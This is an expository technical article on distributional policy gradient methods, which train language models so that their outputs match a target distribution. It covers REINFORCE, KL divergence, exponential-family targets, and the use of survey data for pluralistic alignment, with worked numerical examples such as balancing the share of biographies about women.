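# Distributional policy gradients: training language models to match a target distribution

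## Language models as distributions, and how policy gradients train them

Distributional policy gradient methods train a language model so that its outputs follow a probability distribution the trainer has specified. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) introduced the first of these methods, and later work extended the approach to large pretrained models. Their main tool, the policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. Distributional methods use the policy gradient to match the model's probabilities to the target's, whereas reinforcement learning normally aims to maximize the average reward.

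Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) give a typical use. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote biographies, but only 7% of them were about women, and the trainer wanted half. Each biography may be fine on its own in such a case, so the correction has to act on the whole distribution of outputs.

### A probability for every text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a complete text x is the product of these token probabilities:

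π(x) = π(x₁) × π(x₂ | x₁) × π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The last factor is the probability of a marker that ends the text. Suppose a model gives "She" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "sings" a probability of 0.2 after "She", and the end marker a probability of 0.5 after "She sings". The two-word text then has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. Since the probabilities at each step add up to 1, the probabilities of all possible complete texts also add up to 1. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, though there are too many texts to list.

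Sampling from a distribution in this form and scoring a text under it both take little computation. Sampling means drawing tokens one at a time according to their probabilities, appending each to the text before drawing the next, until the end marker comes up. Scoring means running the model over an existing text and multiplying the token probabilities, which works equally well on text written by a person or another model. Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because the product for a long text can be too small for floating-point numbers to represent accurately.

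In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Parshakova and colleagues point out that a language model is a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The policy π(x) is the model being trained, and the base model a(x) is the pretrained model from which training starts. The policy's probabilities depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, usually written θ.

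### The policy gradient

Let a function R(x) give every text a reward. The policy's expected reward is Σₓ π(x) R(x), and the trainer needs to know which way to move θ in order to raise it. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because it runs over every possible text. REINFORCE, the policy gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the difficulty with one identity from calculus. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(x) = ∇π(x)/π(x), so ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇log π(x), where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. The derivation takes three lines:

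∇ Σₓ π(x) R(x) = Σₓ R(x) ∇π(x)

= Σₓ π(x) R(x) ∇log π(x)

= E_π[R(x) ∇log π(x)]

Here E_π[·] denotes the average over texts sampled from π. We can estimate the gradient by sampling texts from π, multiplying each one's reward by its ∇log π(x), and taking the mean. A step along ∇log π(x) makes the text x more likely, and multiplying by the reward gives texts with larger rewards more weight in the update. The reward R can be anything that returns a number, including a program or a person's rating, because the derivation doesn't require differentiating R.

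The first line assumes that R is independent of θ. If the reward contains the policy's own probabilities, the product rule adds a second term, E_π[∇R(x)], which vanishes only in special cases. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

The average of ∇log π(x) on its own is always zero:

E_π[∇log π(x)] = Σₓ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σₓ π(x) = ∇1 = 0

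Probabilities must sum to 1 for every value of θ, so a change in θ that makes some texts more likely must make others less likely. A trainer can therefore subtract any constant b, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the average gradient. The baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimates, though this effect can be very large.

Suppose a model has two possible outputs, a biography of a woman with probability 0.1 (the GPT-2 figure, rounded up) and a biography of a man with probability 0.9. Its single parameter θ, in the standard logistic form, raises the probability of the woman's biography. Then ∇log π is 0.9 for the woman's biography and −0.1 for the man's, and the average is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, as it must be. If the rewards are 11 for the woman's biography and 10 for the man's, the exact gradient is 0.1 × 11 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.09, so θ should rise.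 But an estimate from one sample is 9.9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so it moves θ the wrong way nine times out of ten. If we subtract the average reward, 10.1, from each reward, the two possible estimates become 0.81 and 0.01. Their average is still 0.09, but both now have the right sign, and the standard deviation of the one-sample estimate falls from 3.27 to 0.24.

In practice, a trainer must estimate the average reward from samples. The gradient estimate stays unbiased only if the baseline for a text does not depend on that text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a simple way to ensure this, which is to sample several answers to the same prompt and use the average reward of the others as the baseline for each answer. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual implementation,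 which minimises −(R(x) − b) log π(x) and treats R(x) − b as a constant during differentiation.

### Learning from samples of a different distribution

REINFORCE requires samples from the current policy, and the current policy changes with every update. Sampling is slow, so trainers like to take several steps on the same batch, and after the first step the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. Importance sampling corrects for this. If the texts come from a distribution q, while the average that matters is the one under p, then

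E_p[f(x)] = E_q[f(x) p(x)/q(x)]

provided that q gives some probability to every text that p does. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. It counts a text more heavily if q produces it too rarely and less heavily if q produces it too often.

Suppose biographies of women are 200 words long and those of men are 100, so the average length under an even split is 150 words. We can estimate this average using samples from the model that writes about women 10% of the time. If ten samples contain one woman and nine men, the woman's biography has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each man's has weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. The weighted average is (5 × 200 + 9 × (5/9) × 100)/10 = 150 words.

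That batch was lucky. About 35% of such batches contain no woman, and the estimate is then 56 words; a batch with two women gives 244. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by ten gives 100 and 169 for the same two batches, both closer to the true value. This variant, called self-normalised importance sampling, has a small bias that disappears as the number of samples grows. It is also practical because any unknown constant factor in p cancels out. Both versions share the technique's basic weakness, which is that the further q is from p, the more the estimate depends on a few rare samples with large weights.

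The two algorithms usually used to maximise reward, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), both use importance weights. PPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. It clips this ratio to remove the incentive to push it outside a narrow band around 1, and takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio but drops the second network, and normalises each answer's reward using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers to the same prompt. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that both algorithms essentially optimise the expected reward.

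In the biography example, the highest expected reward is 11, and only a policy that writes exclusively about women attains it. A one-point difference in reward is enough to drive the share of biographies about women to 100% if training reaches its optimum. Parshakova and colleagues note that with realistic texts, the maximising policy tends to put all its probability on a few sequences. A trainer who wants a mixture has to replace expected reward with a measure of how far the policy's distribution is from the desired one.

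### KL divergence in both directions

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, and it comes in two versions depending on which distribution does the averaging. With p as the target:

Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/π(x))

Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σₓ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x))

Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let the target be an even split between biographies of women and of men. For the policy that writes about women 10% of the time, the forward KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51, and the reverse KL is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The two figures part company as women become rarer:

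| Share of women under the policy | Forward KL(p‖π) | Reverse KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Forward KL grows without limit, because half of the target's weight falls on texts the policy hardly ever writes. Reverse KL levels off at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the missing texts carry almost no weight in an average over the policy's output. If the target instead contains only texts about men and the policy still writes about women 10% of the time, the forward KL is only 0.11, but the reverse KL is infinite because the policy writes texts that have zero probability under the target.

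Much of ordinary language-model training already minimises either the forward or the reverse KL. The forward KL equals −E_p[log π(x)] minus the entropy of p. Because the entropy does not depend on the policy, minimising forward KL means making samples from p as likely as possible under π. Huang and colleagues use this decomposition to describe pretraining as forward KL minimisation, with the training data as p. They contrast it with on-policy distillation, a recent technique in which a student model writes texts, a stronger teacher model scores them, and training minimises the reverse KL from student to teacher. Forward KL in its simplest form requires samples from the target, whereas reverse KL requires samples from the policy and a way to score them under the target. It is less settled which direction gives the better model.

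### Specifying a target, then fitting the policy

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) divides the work into two steps. The trainer first determines the target distribution p, for instance the distribution closest to the base model among those in which half the biographies are about women. The trainer then adjusts the policy to approximate p.

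The first step normally produces a formula P(x), called an energy-based model, that gives every text a non-negative number proportional to its probability. Dividing P(x) by the normalising constant Z, the sum of P(x) over all texts, gives the probability p(x) = P(x)/Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁹⁴ texts of length twenty alone, so calculating Z exactly by enumeration is infeasible. We can still use P to compare the probabilities of two texts, because Z cancels in the ratio. However, P cannot generate text, because it does not give probabilities for the next token.

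Fitting the policy closes that gap. With a large supply of samples from p, ordinary supervised training would be enough. Distributional policy gradients are for the common case where no such supply exists. They draw texts from the policy or a similar model and use importance weights based on P(x) to estimate the gradient of the forward KL.

Keeping the steps separate makes failures easier to diagnose. A model may miss the desired proportion because the formula was wrong, or because the policy never came close to matching a correct formula. Parshakova and colleagues mention an extreme case of the second failure, in which the data have passed through a cryptographic filter. A formula that includes a test for the filter can describe the data perfectly, but no policy could feasibly learn to write, one token at a time, texts that pass the test.

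### Two similar names

"Distributional reinforcement learning" usually refers to methods that model the distribution of the return, the total reward that an agent goes on to collect, as in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017). A gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance has the same average return as a certain payment of 5, but these methods distinguish the two. Their goal is still a high reward rather than a match to a target distribution. Parshakova and colleagues note that this sense of "distributional" differs from theirs.

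Both usages now occur in work on language models, so context does not always distinguish them. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the distribution of rewards that a base model's continuations would earn, and uses it to steer the model's choice of tokens. Its Z is this reward distribution, not the normalising constant. The full phrase "distributional policy gradient" is also ambiguous, since *Sample-based Distributional Policy Gradient* (2020) is about distributions of returns.

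The abbreviation DPG is also ambiguous, because it can stand for deterministic policy gradient, the subject of *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014). A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, typically a continuous quantity such as the force on a robot's joint, and training follows the derivative of the estimated return with respect to that action. A choice among discrete tokens has no such derivative, and a language model must stay random to produce varied text. *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) combines the deterministic gradient with return distributions, so its title contains both confusing words, "distributional" and "deterministic".

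The D in KL-DPG stands for "distributional". Even Elsahar and colleagues, who developed the algorithm, mistakenly expand the name as "KL-adaptive Deterministic Policy Gradient" in their NAVER post, although the same sentence correctly describes it as an adaptation of Distributional Policy Gradients.

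## Preferences about proportions rather than single outputs

Some requirements on a language model apply to each text it writes, and others apply only to the texts taken together. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model that should write only about sports and should mention a female character in half of its texts. Each requirement sets the average of a feature φ(x), which is 1 if the text x has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The sports feature must average 1, which is a pointwise constraint because every text must then be about sports. The feature for female characters must average 0.5, which is a distributional constraint because any individual text may mention one or not.

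A trainer can constrain every output and set a proportion across outputs at the same time. Khalifa and colleagues trained their biography model to write only about scientists, with women making up half. Training raised the share of scientists from 1.2% to 74.7% and the share of women from 7.4% to 28.8%, short of both targets.

### Where these preferences arise

Demographic balance can involve more than gender. Khalifa and colleagues also set target shares for biographies in four professional fields at once: 40% in the arts, 40% in science, 10% in business and 10% in sports. The share of science biographies rose from 1.5% to about 20%, and that of sports biographies fell from 19.5% to 11.9%.

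Opinions are another case. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces a Pew Research Center survey question about what priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. Of the respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said the government should not do it. A model that simulates these respondents should choose each answer about as often as they did. If it always chose "a top priority", the most common answer, it would misrepresent nearly half of them. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) makes the general point that such questions have no single correct answer.

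The preference can also be about how a model solves a problem. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, trained a model to divide its mathematical solutions evenly among English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French, and its programs evenly among five programming languages. Before training, the model wrote almost everything in English and Python. Training on correctness alone also shifts the mix of languages. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, study the mix of reasoning strategies. They measure the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Extra attempts do little to raise that chance if the model repeats one approach.

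When a model generates synthetic data, its proportions become those of the dataset, and another model may then learn them. Jo gives the example of book reviews, which language models tend to make too positive, and suggests matching the distribution of reviews that people write on Goodreads. A specification may also exclude some categories. One target in the programming experiment gives Python and C++ no share and each of the other three languages a third. Excluding Python is a pointwise constraint, because any single Python program violates it, while requiring equal thirds is a distributional constraint.

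### Why a fixed reward cannot demand a mix

Korbak and colleagues state that nobody can define a distributional constraint through a reward for single sequences. The proof is short. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A with probability s and B with probability 1 − s, and their rewards are R_A and R_B. The expected reward is

J(s) = s × R_A + (1 − s) × R_B

For fixed rewards, this is a straight line in s, so it is highest at one end, or equally high everywhere if the line is flat. Suppose an even mix is optimal. Its expected reward, (R_A + R_B)/2, must then be at least as large as both R_A and R_B, which is possible only if the two are equal. But then the line is flat, and a model that always writes A or always writes B is just as good as one that mixes.

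| Reward for A | Reward for B | Expected reward, always B | Expected reward, even mix | Expected reward, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1 |

No choice of rewards makes the even mix the unique maximum. The argument carries over to any number of outputs. If an optimal policy gave some probability to an output with less than the highest reward, the trainer could move that probability to a better output and raise the average, which contradicts optimality. So every output in an optimal mix has the highest reward, and a policy that writes just one of them is optimal too. A fixed reward can permit a mix but can't demand one. (A KL penalty towards the base model makes the objective curved, and a mix can then be the only optimum.)

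Lochab and colleagues prove that when a mathematical problem gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every policy that produces only correct answers has the maximum expected reward, whether it always writes the same solution or spreads its probability over all of them. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) point out that for sequential decisions in general, any fixed reward has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, whereas some goals, such as spreading choices as evenly as possible, require random choices.

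Lochab and colleagues show why training tends to change the proportions of a model's outputs even when the existing mix is acceptable. Suppose a model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to incorrect ones. If correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, the expected reward is 0.4. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable score per output, the exact gradient for each score is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. The gradient is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common solution and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one. The gap between their probabilities therefore widens, even though both are equally correct, and it keeps widening while incorrect answers remain.

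Sampling makes this worse, because a solution with a probability of 1% has only about a 15% chance of appearing in a batch of 16 answers, and if it doesn't appear, nothing in the batch directly reinforces it. Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism on a toy problem with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability. When the outputs started equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to be sampled most often, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

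### Rewards that change with the policy

The proof above assumes that R_A and R_B stay fixed as s changes, so it fails if the rewards depend on s. The simplest reward that Kulkarni and colleagues use is the target share of an output's category minus its current share. If the target is half women and the model writes about women 10% of the time, a woman's biography gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and a man's gets 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. If the share of women overshoots to 70%, a woman's biography gets −0.2 and a man's gets 0.2, so training then favors men's biographies. Both rewards are zero when the share is 50%.

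The same biography can thus earn a positive reward early in training and a negative one later. Its reward depends on what else the model is writing, which a score based on that text alone can't take into account.

Zahavy and colleagues use changing rewards differently. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the current reward, and a second procedure then revises the reward based on the policies so far. In the biography example, the model might write only about women in one round and only about men in the next. The average of the two policies has the desired mix, although neither policy does on its own. Zahavy and colleagues prove their guarantee for the average over rounds, not for the last policy.

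### Where the proportions come from

Equal shares are a common choice, and Lochab and colleagues justify them by robustness rather than fairness. They prove that an even split gives the best worst-case success rate. Suppose a model knows four correct ways to solve a problem, and a change in circumstances makes one of them fail. If the model uses each a quarter of the time, it still succeeds 75% of the time whichever one fails. If it uses one method 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, its success rate may fall to 30%.

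The effect of giving each method an equal share depends on what counts as one method. If the categories are algebra and geometry, algebra gets half. Splitting algebra into two variants and counting each separately raises its total share to two thirds. Anyone who argues for equal shares therefore has to justify the choice of categories.

A trainer could instead take the target from real-world statistics, but these can conflict with equal shares. Jo notes that the target may be the human distribution or a normative ideal such as fairness. The biography model learned from Wikipedia, and ordinary training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data. A target copied from existing biographies would preserve any imbalance in them, which suits a simulation of Wikipedia but not a trainer who wants to correct the imbalance. Targets can also be chosen for other reasons. Khalifa and colleagues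 chose the 40/40/10/10 split of professions to test whether training could raise some shares while holding down others.

Even in surveys, which seem like the firmest source of numbers, the raw counts are often not the final figures. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with Asian public opinion, applies the surveys' demographic weights so that the answers better represent the public. Suppose that 60% of a sample live in cities, compared with half of the country, and that 70% of city dwellers and 40% of everyone else support a policy. The raw figure for support is 58%, and the weighted figure is 55%. The target for a model trained to match "public opinion" therefore depends on how the statisticians weighted the sample.

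### Distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formally defines distributional pluralism, the idea that a model's answers should mirror a population's. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the group is. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this from Overton pluralism, in which an answer presents the whole range of reasonable views, and from steerable pluralism, in which the model adopts a particular perspective on request.

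Overton and steerable pluralism usually don't require control over proportions. For Overton pluralism, a judge can check whether a single answer covers the reasonable views, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a small model to write such answers. For steerable pluralism, *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to take the position of a particular survey respondent or party, mainly by rewarding answers that match the recorded one. The exception is steering towards a group whose members disagree, because the right response is again a distribution.

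Sorensen and colleagues suspected that the usual training of chat models reduces distributional pluralism. They compared pretrained models with versions further trained to follow instructions and human preferences, using a personality questionnaire and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. For Gemma, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, the distance between model and human answers on the US survey data was 0.36 before the further training and 0.52 after it, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, but Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that one of the two GPT-3 versions had been trained from the other.

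Several groups have since trained models on survey results directly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,362 questions with the answers of different US subgroups, such as people living in the South. They trained models to minimise the forward KL, with the distribution of each subgroup's answers as the target. Each question has only a few options, so they could calculate the forward KL exactly from the model's probability for each option. Policy gradients become useful when the outputs are whole texts, because there are too many possible texts to calculate it this way.

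Suh and colleagues evaluated the result with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale of answers to turn one distribution into the other. If most people answered "somewhat likely", a model that favours "very unlikely" gets a larger penalty than one that favours "very likely". They tested on OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists with GlobalOpinionQA as a widely used benchmark. The results for Llama 3 70B, a large Meta model, were as follows:

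| Source of answers | Mean distance from the subgroup's answers |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 |
| Model with the best of the prompts tested | 0.138 |
| Model after training on survey answers | 0.094 |
| Another sample of real respondents | 0.031 |

Across models and test sets, training reduced the model's distance from the respondents by 32% to 46% compared with the best baselines, and the improvement held on a survey from a different institution. But the trained model was still about three times as far from the respondents as another sample of people would be.

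Results on new questions vary. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that models trained on country-level answers did fairly well on new countries but did worse on questions they had not seen in training. Jo trained a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, and cut the mean distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on held-out questions. Changing a single setting for the model's randomness cut it to 0.17 without further training. On a second task, with open answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, the trained model still gave no answer in common with the human panel for about 20% of new questions, down from 30%, and it lost creative ability. That loss may not be general, since the results come from one small model in a workshop paper, but a trainer who checks only the match with human answers would miss it.

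A good match can also be misleading. *Speak vs. Know* ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. Mongolia came second because Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a model with no knowledge of Mongolia could match them by spreading its own answers evenly.

A model can estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, or it can choose an answer itself, in which case its distribution shows up only over many samples. Earlier research cited in *Speak vs. Know* found that the stated percentages were closer to human opinion, while the probabilities behind the model's own choices tended to concentrate on one or two options. This difference matters when deciding whether to use distributional training. A user who wants to forecast a poll can ask for the percentages, and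 a trainer can score that single answer against the real poll. But simulating a thousand respondents requires the choices themselves to have the right proportions.

### Objections to matching a population

Popular opinions can be false or harmful. If a fifth of the population believes a false medical claim, a model that mirrors the population will repeat it in a fifth of its answers on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest matching only the distribution of views within a window considered reasonable. If opinion divides 60/30/10 and the last view falls outside the window, the other two are rescaled to 67% and 33%. This helps, but whoever sets the window then largely decides which views the model can express.

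Suh and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how their models are used. They intend them for the early stages of survey research, such as piloting questions and finding groups to sample more heavily, not as a replacement for human participants. For that purpose, the model should predict common false beliefs too. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a descriptive approach. The objection applies when someone uses the description as advice. It is a good reason not to make a population's opinions the default for a general assistant, but no reason to avoid them in a simulator.

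Matching a population's views may also serve individual users badly. Suppose 60% of users hold one view and 40% hold another, and the model answers at random in the same proportions. The chance that a user gets an answer matching their view is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A model that always gave the majority view would do better, at 60%, and one given each user's view could reach 100%. Sorensen and colleagues reply that different forms of pluralism suit different uses, and that randomness is unwelcome where an operator needs tight control, as in customer support. The proportions matter to someone who looks at many answers together, but a person who asks one question is usually better off with a range of views or an answer suited to them.

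The hardest question is who may set the target proportions. Sorensen and colleagues ask whom a general model such as ChatGPT should represent, and leave the answer open. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which concerns models that make decisions for organisations, warns that training on aggregated preferences may build in a consensus that particular institutions don't share. One reply is that a model's outputs have some proportions whether or not anyone chooses them. Nobody decided that 7% of the biographies should be about women, and a written target of 50% at least gives critics a figure to dispute. This supports stating the target openly, but it doesn't establish anyone's right to choose it.

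Sorensen and colleagues discuss a representative jury whose members rate individual responses. A formula combines the ratings into one score, and training maximises that score. The score is still a fixed reward, so the linearity argument applies however fairly the jurors were picked. To require a mix of responses, the jury would have to decide on the proportions directly.

### A test for distributional preferences

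A preference is distributional if a judge who sees only one output cannot tell whether that output meets it.

| Preference | Does one output settle it? |
|---|---|
| Every biography is about a scientist | Yes |
| Half of the biographies are about women | No |
| Each answer covers the main reasonable views | Yes |
| Answers match the results of a survey | No |
| Each solution is correct | Yes |
| Correct solutions divide evenly among four methods | No |
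| No reply contains an insult | Yes |
| At most 1% of replies are in French | No |

If a judge can tell whether a preference is met by looking at one output, a reward or filter for single outputs can express it. Otherwise, the judge needs to know how often the model produces each kind of output. Which case applies can depend on what counts as one output. If a user asks for ten biographies in one reply and wants half of them to be about women, the judge can count them. But if ten users each ask for one biography, the judge can't tell from any single reply whether the model is meeting that target.

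## Turning desired proportions into a target distribution

Infinitely many distributions meet the requirement that half of all biographies be about women. A model could meet it by picking at random between one fixed biography of a woman and one fixed biography of a man, or by writing gibberish that uses female pronouns half the time. Among the distributions that meet the constraints, Khalifa and colleagues target the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, a(x). The base model already writes fluent and varied text, so they want the target to depart from it only as far as the constraints require.

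### Deriving the target

Let φ₁, …, φₖ be the features and μ̄₁, …, μ̄ₖ their desired averages. The problem is to

minimise Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/a(x))

subject to Σₓ p(x) φᵢ(x) = μ̄ᵢ for every i, and Σₓ p(x) = 1.

The divergence here is KL(p‖a) rather than KL(a‖p), which would be infinite for any target that excludes texts the base model writes.

The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price to each constraint. Let λᵢ be the price for the i-th average and ν the price for the total probability. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

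log(p(x)/a(x)) + 1 − Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x) − ν = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = a(x) exp(Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)) / Z

The constant Z absorbs ν and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The unnormalised target is P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)), where λ·φ(x) is short for the sum. The distributions of this form, one for each choice of λ, make up an exponential family.

For a yes/no feature, the formula multiplies the base probability of every text with the property by exp(λ), then rescales all the probabilities. A positive λ makes the property more common and a negative one makes it rarer. The feature can also be a score. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) uses a classifier's rating, between 0 and 1, of the regard a text shows for a religious group. GPT-2's texts about Muslims averaged 0.385, and the desired average was 0.568, the figure for texts about Christians. With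 a score, the weight rises smoothly, and going from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the weight by the same factor as going from 0.6 to 0.8.

### From 7.4% to 50%

With one yes/no feature, we can find λ by hand. In the biography example, the base rate is 7.4% and the desired share is 50%. After multiplication by exp(λ), the women's biographies have a total weight of 0.074 × exp(λ), and the rest have 0.926. The two must be equal, so

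exp(λ) = 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5, and λ ≈ 2.53

The normalising constant is Z = 0.926 + 0.926 = 1.852. Every biography of a woman becomes 12.5/1.852 ≈ 6.8 times as likely as before, and every other biography about 0.54 times as likely. The KL divergence from the base model is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.65

in nats, the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms. The formula λ·μ̄ − ln Z gives the same number: 2.53 × 0.5 − 0.62 ≈ 0.65.

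We can use samples from the base model to estimate averages under this target, but the uneven weights reduce their value. A typical batch of 10,000 contains 740 biographies of women with weight 12.5 and 9,260 others with weight 1. The effective sample size measures what such a batch is worth:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 18,520² / (740 × 12.5² + 9,260) ≈ 2,740

For an average unrelated to gender, the weighted batch is about as precise as 2,740 samples drawn directly from the target. This figure would be 10,000 if all the weights were equal.

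The same calculation for other desired shares gives:

| Desired share of women | exp(λ) | λ | KL from the base model (nats) | What 10,000 base samples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.14 | 0.08 | 8,120 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.53 | 0.65 | 2,740 |
| 90% | 113 | 4.72 | 2.03 | 910 |
| 99% | 1,239 | 7.12 | 2.52 | 760 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 2.60 | 740 |

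The value of λ is also the rate at which the KL divergence rises with the desired share. At a 50% share, λ is about 2.53, so one more percentage point adds about 0.025 nats.

### Why there is only one answer

The derivation finds a point where the derivatives vanish, which doesn't by itself prove that the point is the minimum or that no other distribution does equally well. A short argument settles both. Let c be any distribution that meets the constraints. Then

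KL(c‖a) = Σₓ c(x) log(c(x)/p(x)) + Σₓ c(x) log(p(x)/a(x))

The first sum is KL(c‖p). In the second, log(p(x)/a(x)) equals λ·φ(x) − log Z, and its average depends only on the averages of the features. Those are the same under c and under p, because both meet the constraints. We can therefore replace c by p in that average, which turns the second sum into KL(p‖a):

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

Since KL(c‖p) is positive unless c and p are identical, p is closer to the base model than any other distribution that meets the constraints. The equation is called the Pythagorean identity because it has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. By the same analogy, p is the projection of the base model onto the set of distributions that meet the constraints.

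The identity also shows how much further any other model that meets the constraint diverges from the base model. Consider a model that writes about women half the time but always uses the same text for them, which makes up a thousandth of the base model's biographies of women. Its divergence from the target is 0.5 × ln 1,000 ≈ 3.45 nats. Adding the target's own divergence from the base model, 0.65 nats, gives a total of 4.10 nats. The minimal-KL rule therefore strongly disfavours such a collapse, although the constraint alone permits it.

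*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that arguments of this kind can replace Lagrange multipliers altogether. The proof needs no calculus once someone has guessed the exponential form.

The rule is much older than language models. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that when only some averages are known, one should assume the least specific distribution that matches them, which is the one with the highest entropy. His principle is the special case of the rule in which the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. Imre Csiszár worked out the geometry for other base distributions in 1975, and Khalifa and colleagues take their theorem from a 2004 tutorial by Csiszár and Paul Shields. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu applied exponential families to whole sentences in 2001. Khalifa and colleagues learned of this work only while finishing their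 paper.

### When every output must pass a test

If all the constraints are pointwise, the solution is simpler. Let b(x) be 1 if the text x passes every test and 0 otherwise. A distribution that meets the constraints must give zero probability to every text that fails. Every passing text has the same feature values, all equal to 1, so the factor exp(λ·φ(x)) is the same for all of them and cancels when we normalise. What remains is the filtered target:

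p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z

Z is the share of the base model's outputs that pass, and the target's KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/Z). We don't need to find a λ. We can sample from this target exactly by drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that fail, but this is slow when the property is rare. Khalifa and colleagues took roughly 48 hours to sample a million texts from GPT-2, of which 4,600 contained the word "amazing".

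The last rows of the table show the exponential form approaching the filtered target as the desired share approaches 100%. λ grows without limit, because any finite λ leaves some probability on the unwanted texts. Each tenfold reduction in the unwanted share adds about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to λ. The target's KL divergence and effective sample size remain finite in the limit.

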